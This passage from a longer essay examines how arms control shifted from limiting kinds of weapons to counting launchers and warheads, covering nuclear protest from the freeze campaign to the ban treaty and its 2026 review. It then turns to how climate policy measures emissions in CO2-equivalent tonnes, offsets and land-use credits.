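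Over the next decade, both governments kept to the limit, and the number of missile launchers hardly changed. But the number of warheads in the American strategic force rose from fewer than 6,000 to more than 9,000, and in the Soviet force from about 2,500 to more than 7,000. Much of the Soviet growth was in large, accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each. As the example above shows, such missiles make a first strike look advantageous, so the danger the limit was meant to reduce grew.

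### From launchers to warheads

Later negotiators improved the measure. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 and largely observed, although the Senate never approved it, set a separate ceiling for launchers of missiles with MIRVs. It also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, limited the total number of warheads, counting an agreed number for each missile according to its type. Under New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

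Bombers remained an exception. Each one counted as a single warhead under New START, although a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, about 1,370 American warheads were on ballistic missiles and another 300 were at bomber bases. The American plan for complying with the treaty allowed for 60 nuclear bombers, which gives two different totals:

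- Under the treaty's rule: 1,370 + 60 = 1,430 warheads, which is 120 below the ceiling.
- With the weapons at the bases: 1,370 + 300 = 1,670 warheads, which is 120 above it.

The rule had a reasonable defence. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and their crews can turn back, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack, and Schelling's argument would favour them over missiles in silos. American and Russian bombers were also not normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons, so counting only the weapons aboard would have given zero. Counting one per bomber was a compromise between zero and a full load.

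The treaty's larger gap was that it did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons. Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the ceiling, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a regularly updated count, that Russia's military has about 4,400 warheads in all, including 1,794 for short-range weapons.

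### Myrdal's charge and Schelling's complaint

Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973, concluded that the superpowers had never seriously tried to disarm. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she wrote that each made generous proposals but attached conditions the other was bound to reject. Each could then blame the other and keep building weapons. In her view, they had a common interest in managing the arms race and in keeping smaller countries out of it. The agreements they did reach mostly prohibited what neither wanted to do. The 1963 test ban, for instance, ended their atmospheric tests, but the two countries went on to conduct more tests underground than they had conducted in total before it.

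The MIRV episode is Myrdal's best evidence that negotiation was only a performance. American officials had justified these missiles as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but the United States kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty had kept those defences very small. Her account explains less well why the two governments later accepted deep cuts and intrusive inspections, since they had little reason to do so if they were only performing. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s and supporters of the 2017 treaty banning the weapons continued to press her demand from outside the negotiations.

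Schelling became disillusioned too, for a nearly opposite reason. His article "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" appeared in the winter of 1985-86, and Krepon quotes it at length in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk essay of the same title. Schelling complained of a "shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers". He thought the talks on offensive weapons had been mostly mindless, because nobody had a theory of what the talks were for. People assumed that fewer weapons were better without giving a reason. Governments even matched their rival's weapons whether or not they wanted them, so that negotiations seemed to drive the arms race. Schelling wanted to limit weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles or that were easy to destroy, and worried much less about the total.

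Schelling was describing something close to Merton's goal displacement, but Myrdal would not have accepted Schelling's remedy. She wanted lower numbers because she wanted the weapons abolished, while Schelling wrote that hardly anyone who took arms control seriously believed zero was the goal.

Their disagreement comes from different views of what causes wars. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes people who blame military and industrial interests, and therefore want disarmament, from people who blame certain weapons, and want a stable balance. A third group blames aggressive states and wants treaties that leave its own side stronger. Successful agreements have usually served more than one of these purposes, and the ABM Treaty served all three. People with different purposes can support the same limit on numbers without agreeing on what it is meant to achieve. That may be why negotiations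 came to focus on numbers, and it suggests that the talks Schelling wanted, based on a clear theory, would have had fewer supporters.

### What the treaties can claim

Schelling exempted the ABM Treaty from his criticism. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. In the earlier example, a defence that could never stop 1,000 missiles might stop the 500 that survive a first strike. Building one could therefore look like preparation for an attack, and the other side would add missiles to get through it. By giving up nationwide defences, both governments accepted that their cities would stay exposed. The treaty lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, and Krepon credits it with making possible the ceilings on offensive missiles and later the deep cuts. It is hard to know how much the treaty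 prevented, because the interceptors of the 1970s worked badly. The United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of completing it.

The evidence on verification is firmer. In 1972 both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and set up a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with suspicions of cheating. American satellites later found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. After years of denial, the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, inspectors watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles, and New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

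Defenders also cite the fall in the world's nuclear stockpile, which Kristensen and colleagues put at 83 per cent, from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Officials often attribute the fall to arms control agreements, but the researchers note that the vast majority of it came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended.

Treaties required at most roughly 40 per cent of the reduction in warheads. In 1990, as START I neared completion, the two sides declared about 10,600 American and 10,300 Soviet strategic warheads. New START eventually limited each side to 1,550. If treaties are credited with that whole reduction, they account for 17,800 warheads, or about 31 per cent of the 58,000 that disappeared. Adding every warhead that the INF Treaty's missiles could carry raises the share to a little under 40 per cent. These figures are approximate because the counting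 rules changed in between. They are also generous to the treaties, none of which required anyone to destroy a warhead. A country could comply by taking the warhead off its missile and storing it.

Other causes account for the rest. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and fell by thousands over the next two decades as the armed forces retired old short-range weapons. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their remaining short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Russia could not afford to maintain the Soviet arsenal, and under a commercial agreement of 1993 it sold the United States uranium from the equivalent of 20,000 warheads as reactor fuel. The upper limit leaves out indirect effects. Bush and Gorbachev might not have acted so quickly without the habits of contact and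 inspection that earlier treaties had created, though nobody can measure that.

It is harder still to say whether arms control made war less likely. The superpowers avoided a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but they also had deterrence and some luck. Sceptics say that countries can get treaties only when they don't need them. Krepon replies in Arms Control Wonk that deterrence consists of threats and is dangerous without some restraint. He adds that successive agreements reinforced the idea that nuclear weapons are unlike any others and that armies should not use them. He concedes that arms control mostly failed in its aim of saving money, because presidents won senators' votes for treaties by agreeing to new weapons programmes. He also argues that numbers, though perhaps a crude measure, let other countries see whether the nuclear powers are keeping any part of their promise under the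 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The two governments stopped exchanging data, although both said they would stay within the treaty's limits. President Putin later proposed that they keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States had not accepted when it expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what a new treaty should contain.

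The US government said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). China has consistently refused, saying its arsenal is far smaller. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", since they would need long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

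Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed in 1985. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits and gave no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply. The language of catastrophe has therefore outlasted the numerical limits on weapons. Daryl Kimball, who has long campaigned for treaties that set such limits, pointed out in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and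 France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. In early December no negotiations were under way.

The treaty's end has also made the weapons harder to count. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that they can no longer check their estimates against official figures on American and Russian deployments. They estimate that about 9,745 warheads were available for military use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The increase was partly due to their reassessment of Russia's forces. China's total rose from about 600 to 620. More than 2,000 warheads, nearly all American or Russian, were ready for launch at short notice. The world total was still falling, but only because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that publishes these estimates, forecasts in *Increasing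 focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the total will probably start to rise in the coming years.

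## Nuclear protest: a campaign absorbed and a treaty made outside

Most people leave nuclear policy to specialists. *How to Save the World*, Meyer's study of American campaigns against the bomb, explains why the public sometimes takes an interest. Experts who disagree usually trust the system to hear them out and avoid gross mistakes. When that trust fails, the losing side appeals to the public. This happened around 1980. The Senate had failed to approve SALT II, and President Reagan, who took office in 1981, spoke of "winnable" nuclear wars (Meyer and Imig, 1993, *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors*).

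The protest movement that followed, the nuclear freeze, appealed to a government that had nuclear weapons, while a second campaign, begun in 2007, worked mainly through governments without them. Both tried to turn attention from the balance of forces back to the catastrophe of nuclear war.

### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst who had worked at SIPRI, circulated a *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. The two countries would keep the weapons they already had, about 50,000 between them. Forsberg wanted much deeper disarmament later, but she began with a halt because she thought a majority of Americans would support it. The campaign had therefore narrowed its demands before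 any politician got involved.

The campaign stressed how much harm nuclear weapons could do. Doctors toured the country describing what a single warhead would do to each audience's city. Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that a nuclear war might cause human extinction.

A complete halt would have stopped the accurate multiple-warhead missiles then under development, which gave each side a reason to strike first. It also looked easier to verify than SALT's limits. If all new missiles were banned, a single test flight would prove a violation, whereas under SALT II analysts argued over whether a modified missile differed too much from the old one. A halt to production was harder to verify, because satellites could not show whether a factory was still assembling warheads. Reagan's officials objected that a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead in large land-based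 missiles and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate reductions. Schelling's reasoning suggests that a freeze would also block safer weapons, so neither country could replace a vulnerable missile with one that was harder to find.

The proposal for a nuclear freeze spread through local votes. In November 1980 it won in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts and carried most of the towns there that voted for Reagan the same day. On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, about a million people rallied in New York. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

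### The response in Washington

The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983. The version that passed did not bind the president, and an amendment would have ended the freeze unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

Meanwhile, politicians were looking for ways to answer public concern and still build new weapons. The main dispute was over the MX, a land-based missile with ten accurate warheads. In December 1982 Congress had refused to pay for its production, largely because nobody had found a convincing way to protect it from attack. Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a small missile with a single warhead, and counting warheads instead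 of launchers in future treaties. Several Democrats, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, agreed to support the MX in return for the small missile and a more flexible American position in arms talks.

The commission had accepted the arms controllers' criticism of launcher counts, but their reasoning also counted against putting the MX in silos. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, 200 Soviet warheads could have destroyed 100 MX missiles carrying 1,000 warheads. On 24 May the House nevertheless voted 239 to 186 to release money to develop and test the missile. Three weeks earlier, 278 members had voted for the freeze, and since the House has 435 seats, at least 82 members must have voted for both. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles and cancelled the small missile in 1992.

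Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn proposed another alternative, the build-down, in which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. Reagan adopted a more complicated version in October 1983. Under a freeze, the United States could not have deployed any of the 1,000 warheads on the planned MX force. Under a simple two-for-one build-down, it could have deployed all of them by retiring 2,000 older ones. The total would have fallen by 1,000, which sounded better than a freeze, but the new warheads were much better at destroying silos.

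*Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer, 1993) uses the freeze to study how American political institutions cope with dissident movements, and relates the design of those institutions to James Madison's ideas. Madison wanted a government divided into many parts so that no single faction could capture it. A campaign can nearly always find a hearing somewhere in such a system, but it seldom gets enough power to win everything it demands. Meyer and Imig describe something similar in the civil rights movement. The Kennedy administration steered campaigners towards voter registration, and the movement split between people willing to work inside institutions for gradual gains and people who kept protesting for more.

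Downs had attributed the decline of public interest partly to boredom and discouragement, but Meyer thinks this misses how movements interact with government. In Meyer's account, people stop marching when politicians appear able to manage the problem, whether or not they have solved it, because mass protest takes a lot of effort and no longer seems urgent. A movement also depends on simple demands, and it was easier to organise a march around "stop" than against a two-for-one replacement ratio.

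The votes of May 1983 fit this account well. Congress co-opted the campaign more by taking up its demand than by recruiting campaigners such as Forsberg. But politicians had to offer concessions in exchange for calm, and these may have mattered more than the resolution.

### Credit for the INF Treaty

Several historians and political scientists think the protests influenced nuclear policy. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argued that protest had repeatedly made American governments, including Reagan's, more willing to negotiate. Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) makes a broader case that protest around the world had influence. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the White House had taken the freeze campaign seriously as a threat to its weapons programme and to the president's re-election.

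Reagan's language changed early. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them. Talks on strategic weapons opened in Geneva that June.

Others give more credit to Reagan himself. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates his turn towards conciliation to the months around the end of 1983, when a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders and Reagan became more worried about an accidental war. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) presents him as a sincere abolitionist long before the freeze. Meyer points out that memoirs and interviews are poor evidence because officials prefer to take the credit. He suggests looking instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests, but these are difficult to identify in the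 1980s because so much else was changing.

Judging by the dates, the movement seems to have had more to do with the return to negotiation than with the INF Treaty of 1987. In November 1981, after hundreds of thousands of people had marched in Western European cities against new American missiles, Reagan offered to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. The American missiles arrived in late 1983 despite the protests, and Soviet negotiators walked out. By the time Mikhail Gorbachev accepted similar terms in 1987, the American campaign had lost most of its strength.

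Supporters of Reagan's policy conclude that the deployments gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. But Reagan might not have made such a sweeping offer without mass protests, and a more cautious Soviet leader might have kept refusing it. Meyer suggests an indirect effect, in which the revival of arms control gave Gorbachev room to continue the reforms that ended the Cold War. That is plausible but hard to test.

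Whatever its causes, the treaty went further than the freeze would have on the missiles it covered. A freeze in 1980 would have kept the new American missiles out of Europe but left in place the Soviet ones already deployed. Under the treaty, the two governments destroyed both. Meyer's account of absorption is therefore compatible with the case for the movement's influence. The government's concessions helped to end the campaign, and some of them probably reduced the danger.

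### From numbers to effects

The second campaign grew partly out of the first. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors founded in 1980, launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007. ICAN took its method from the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs. In both, sympathetic governments had described what the weapons did to people and then negotiated a ban without waiting for the main producers.

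In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told diplomats that nobody could adequately help the survivors of a nuclear attack. The Hiroshima bomb had killed or injured about nine in ten of the city's doctors and nurses. A month later, at their five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties expressed concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons".

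Norway, Mexico and Austria followed this with three conferences in 2013 and 2014. Scientists, aid workers and survivors spoke about burns, radiation, ruined harvests and the lack of any plausible relief effort. This change of subject let countries without nuclear weapons speak with more authority, because they had little to contribute on warhead ceilings but were as exposed to fallout and famine as anyone else. Attendance rose from 127 governments in Oslo to 158 in Vienna. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had stayed away from Oslo, calling it a distraction, but the United States and Britain came to Vienna.

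Supporters of a ban then took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which votes by majority. Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty work by consensus, so any government can block an agreement, but in the Assembly the nuclear-armed states could only vote no or stay away. On 7 July 2017, 122 states approved the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

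The treaty bans its parties from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, from hosting another country's weapons, and from helping anyone else do these things. A nuclear-armed state may destroy its weapons before joining, or join first and destroy them on an agreed timetable. The treaty also requires parties to help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons in their territory. It came into force in January 2021. Its supporters include Austria, Ireland, Mexico, several Pacific islands affected by nuclear tests, and South Africa, which secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them.

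### Why the nuclear-armed states and their allies refuse

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They said that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years and that the ban did nothing about North Korea's weapons. Most of their allies rely on an American promise of nuclear protection, and some have American bombs on their soil, so these allies could not join without changing their defence policy.

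Critics also find the treaty weak on verification. The parties agreed that a "competent international authority" would check that a nuclear-armed state had disarmed, but they did not create one. They also did not require every member to accept the most intrusive inspections of its civilian nuclear industry. Supporters reply that a prohibition can come before the means to enforce it, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. That example is not very reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

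A political objection is that the ban puts pressure mostly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby parliaments and pension funds in London or Amsterdam, but a Russian or Chinese citizen has little chance of doing the same. If the stigma worked only in the West, Western states might disarm while Russia and China kept their weapons.

The deepest disagreement is over what the humanitarian evidence proves. Supporters of the ban say no one should rely on weapons with such effects. Defenders of deterrence agree about the effects but say fear of them prevents war. Better descriptions of a nuclear war cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about how likely war is with and without the weapons.

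### The UN panel on nuclear war

Governments nevertheless disagreed over whether to study the effects of nuclear war again. The ban treaty's scientific advisers suggested a new United Nations study in December 2023, and Ireland and New Zealand put forward a resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that 144 states supported the resolution in committee on 1 November 2024. Only France, Russia and Britain voted against it. China voted in favour and the United States abstained.

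The UK government argued in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that ample research existed and that a panel "could not change our collective understanding of the horror of a nuclear war". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that had lobbied for the study, concluded that its opponents wanted to keep the facts from the public. That conclusion is too harsh, but the British did overlook a scientific dispute. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, mostly through famine after soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight. Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had calculated in 2018 that a smaller war between the same countries would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies assumed, and would have little effect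 on the climate. The United Nations says its last comparable study dates from 1988.

In its resolution, the General Assembly asks the panel's 21 experts to examine effects "on a local, regional and planetary scale", from the first days to later decades (UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The panel can therefore consider the full severity of a nuclear war, but it has no mandate to recommend remedies. In April 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the possible consequences existential but said the aim was not "to be alarmist or to sensationalize" (*Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). One of the panel's deputy chairs, the Nagasaki survivor and doctor Masao Tomonaga, had already told reporters that it hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. Neither famine estimate supports a claim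 that strong. The panel first met in September 2025 and is due to report in 2027.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty review of 2026

The humanitarian campaign won its first official wording at the 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomats weakened that wording at the review that ended on 22 May 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026) traced the changes through four drafts in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, and InDepthNews published a comparison of the last two.

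| Subject | Earlier wording | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic consequences | Of "any use" of nuclear weapons, then of "the use" | Of "nuclear war" |
| Past disarmament promises | Reaffirmed | Recalled |
| Demand on nuclear-armed states | "Urge" | "Call on" |
| Reducing nuclear risk | A step towards elimination | "Strategic risk reduction" |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Included | Deleted |

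Changing "any use" to "nuclear war" narrowed the range of harms but kept the most severe one. A single bomb on a city or an army might not count as a nuclear war, so Sethi and Samudra think the new wording implicitly made some uses acceptable. Mexico's delegates objected that the world's knowledge of the humanitarian consequences comes from two bombs and thousands of tests, none of them part of a nuclear war between two armed sides. The change is the opposite of what officials are usually accused of, which is dropping the catastrophe and keeping the smaller problems.

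The range of remedies also shrank. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the passages removed or weakened included calls for a successor to New START, a policy of no first use and a halt to producing bomb material. More text on crisis communications and contacts between armed forces took their place. Such measures could prevent an accidental war, but the New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states, objected that the nuclear powers were making disarmament depend on "strategic stability", a condition they would judge for themselves.

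Campaigners did keep some of the wording they wanted. The last draft still mentioned the ban treaty and contained new references to the human and environmental damage from nuclear testing, as IPS reported. None of this wording took effect, because the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and never put the text to a decision. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. Diluting the text had therefore not secured an agreement, and the review ended without one for the third time in a row.

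### The ban treaty's first review

The parties to the ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also called for human control over nuclear weapons, a demand that had dropped out of the other text in May. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts 75 parties, with another 26 signatories and 46 observers attending. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

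Consensus is easier to reach without the nuclear powers. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties approved the declaration and nine decisions. One decision creates a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear weapons and tests with offers of help, but the parties postponed a trust fund to pay for it in the long term. Non-nuclear states can do this useful work by themselves. It may also be how the treaty's work starts to become routine, since the parties could spend decades helping victims without any reduction in the number of warheads. So far, though, they still demand abolition.

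Melissa Parke, the head of ICAN, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers although they did not attend. She noted that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and that France had widened its compensation law. The timing suggests the conference may have played a part, but veterans and islanders had campaigned on these issues for decades, and neither step affects the weapons in service.

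The freeze campaigners could vote against the people who were ordering the missiles, an advantage the ban's supporters lack. Reagan needed money from Congress and a second term, so he had to offer the campaigners something. Most governments in the ban treaty have no comparable influence over Washington, Moscow or Beijing. They were free to keep their whole demand partly because they had nobody to bargain with. Meyer warns against judging any movement by its largest demand, since protesters nearly always ask for more than they expect to get. Even by a more modest standard, the ban has yet to produce anything like the INF Treaty, though it has been in force for less than six years.

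Some of the treaty's sympathisers are impatient. In the Arms Control Association's statement to the review conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff said the treaty had strengthened the norm against nuclear weapons but had "not put adequate pressure" on the states that have them. She asked the treaty's members to press the major nuclear powers to stop enlarging their forces, adding warheads to existing missiles or developing new types of weapon. Forsberg had asked for much the same thing in 1980, when only two countries needed to agree.

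## Climate policy: from dangerous interference to tonnes of carbon dioxide

The nuclear ban treaty has no nuclear-armed members, but nearly every large polluter joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in 1992. Under Article 2, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the convention's aim is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous" human interference with the climate. This should happen soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to stay safe and economies to develop sustainably.

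Scientists and officials had used stronger language at a 1988 conference in Toronto, warning that the consequences of altering the atmosphere could be "second only to a global nuclear war" and calling for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions by 2005. The 1992 negotiators set no binding target and did not define "dangerous". In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, said the word's meaning would change with scientific knowledge, social values and political priorities.

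The parties went into much more detail about how to count emissions. Each industrialised country had to compile a regular inventory. Officials calculate most emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor, and rarely measure the gases directly. For example, they multiply the tonnes of coal burned by the CO2 each tonne releases, or the number of dairy cows by the methane a cow belches in a year. Governments put a number on "dangerous" only in 2010, when they adopted a limit of 2°C of warming. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to stay well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C. Scientists could then estimate how many more tonnes of CO2 the world could emit before it passed each limit.

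### One unit for several gases

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to reduce their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The target covered CO2, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of fluorinated industrial gas. The European Union and Japan had wanted to limit only the first three gases. American negotiators wanted a single target covering all six, so that each government could cut whichever was cheapest.

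A single target for several gases requires a way to compare them, and the negotiators chose global warming potential. To calculate it, scientists divide the extra heat that one tonne of a gas traps over a chosen period by the heat that one tonne of CO2 traps over the same period. Multiplying a country's tonnes of each gas by that gas's ratio gives its emissions in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which became climate policy's working measure.

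A gas's global warming potential depends heavily on the period chosen. In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC put methane's at 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years. Tonne for tonne, methane traps far more heat than CO2, but it has a lifetime of only about 12 years, whereas much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries. Most of a tonne of methane has gone by year 20, so the total heat it has trapped grows by only about a quarter over the next 80 years, while the total for CO2 grows to about 3.7 times its 20-year value. The 100-year figure for methane is therefore about 84 × 1.25 ÷ 3.7, or roughly 28.

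One million tonnes of methane therefore counts as 84 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent over 20 years, but 28 million over 100 years. Suppose a country emits that much methane each year, along with 100 million tonnes of CO2. It then replaces some of its coal with natural gas, which is mostly methane. Its CO2 emissions fall by a fifth, but leaks from wells and pipes raise its methane emissions by a quarter.

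| Million tonnes a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Methane | 1 | 1.25 | +25% |
| CO2-equivalent over 100 years | 100 + 28 = 128 | 80 + 35 = 115 | −10% |
| CO2-equivalent over 20 years | 100 + 84 = 184 | 80 + 105 = 185 | +0.5% |

The government can announce a 10 per cent cut by using the 100-year figure, while its critics can use the 20-year figure to show that it has achieved nothing. Both calculations are correct. The choice depends on whether people care more about warming in the next two decades or over the century, which is partly a question of values. Parties to the Paris Agreement report 100-year figures. New York State's climate law uses the 20-year figure. In 2023 Governor Kathy Hochul considered switching to the 100-year figure to reduce the cost of a planned carbon charge, but backed down when environmental groups protested.

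The 100-year figure can also make a steady source of methane look identical to a steady source of CO2 in an inventory, although their effects on temperature differ. If a herd of cattle emits the same amount of methane every year for decades, the old methane breaks down about as fast as new methane arrives, and the herd adds little further warming. A power station with constant CO2 emissions keeps adding to a growing stock. In 2018, Myles Allen and colleagues at Oxford proposed a formula that gives more weight to changes in methane emissions than to their level. It tracks temperature better, but it is generous to countries that already have large herds, because they get credit for any reduction while the warming they have already caused is treated as the baseline. New Zealand has a separate target for farm methane, which its government cut in 2025 from a reduction of at least 24 per cent by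 2050 to one of at least 14 per cent, so a separate target doesn't make a country more ambitious.

The exchange rate caused the most trouble when people began to trade on it. The Kyoto Protocol allowed rich countries to meet part of their targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones. HFC-23, a fluorinated gas, is a waste product of making refrigerant, and destroying one tonne of it earned 11,700 credits. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Factories could make more money from destroying the waste than from selling the refrigerant. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that plants in Russia had produced more waste gas than ever once they could earn credits for destroying it. Governments eventually regulated HFC-23 directly, through an amendment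 to the ozone treaty.

### Sinks, offsets and net zero

Trees take CO2 out of the air, so the Kyoto negotiators let countries include some changes in land use in their totals. Australian farmers cleared a great deal of land in 1990, the base year, but were clearing much less by the 1997 talks. Australia's negotiators won a clause that added emissions from this clearing to its base-year total, and a target that let its emissions rise 8 per cent above that total. Australia met the target easily, although its emissions from everything except land use had risen by more than a quarter by 2012.

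Lower emissions from land use have also recently offset increases from other sources worldwide. Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2025, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Net CO2 emissions from land use fell by about 0.5 billion tonnes, partly because 2024 was an exceptional year for wildfires. Emissions from everything else must therefore have risen by roughly 0.4 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts the increase from fossil fuels at between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent. UNEP does not claim that emissions have peaked, because the total is uncertain by 5.5 billion tonnes either way.

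A tonne of carbon in a tree is also less secure than a tonne left in a coal seam, because the tree can burn. California's offset programme sets aside some forest credits to cover a hundred years of fire losses. Grayson Badgley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that fires had used up at least 95 per cent of those credits within a decade.

An offset lets a polluter pay for somebody else's emissions cut instead of making its own. If a cement company emits a million tonnes and buys a million credits, it can report net emissions of zero. The atmosphere is no worse off if the seller has prevented a million tonnes of emissions that would otherwise have happened. But nobody can observe what would have happened, and sellers who protect forests earn more if they predict that loggers would have cut down most of the trees. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Thales West and colleagues compared 26 forest projects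 with similar unprotected areas and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. In 2024, Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed nearly a billion tonnes of credits of several types and concluded that less than 16 per cent represented real reductions.

The geographer Mike Hulme opened a lecture with a parody of carbon offsets, a website called CheatNeutral that charged unfaithful people £2.50 to pay someone else to stay faithful (Hulme 2019, *Morality by numbers?*). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a stranger's fidelity does nothing for a betrayed partner, whereas a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. The stronger objection to offsets is that many of the emissions cuts people paid for never took place.

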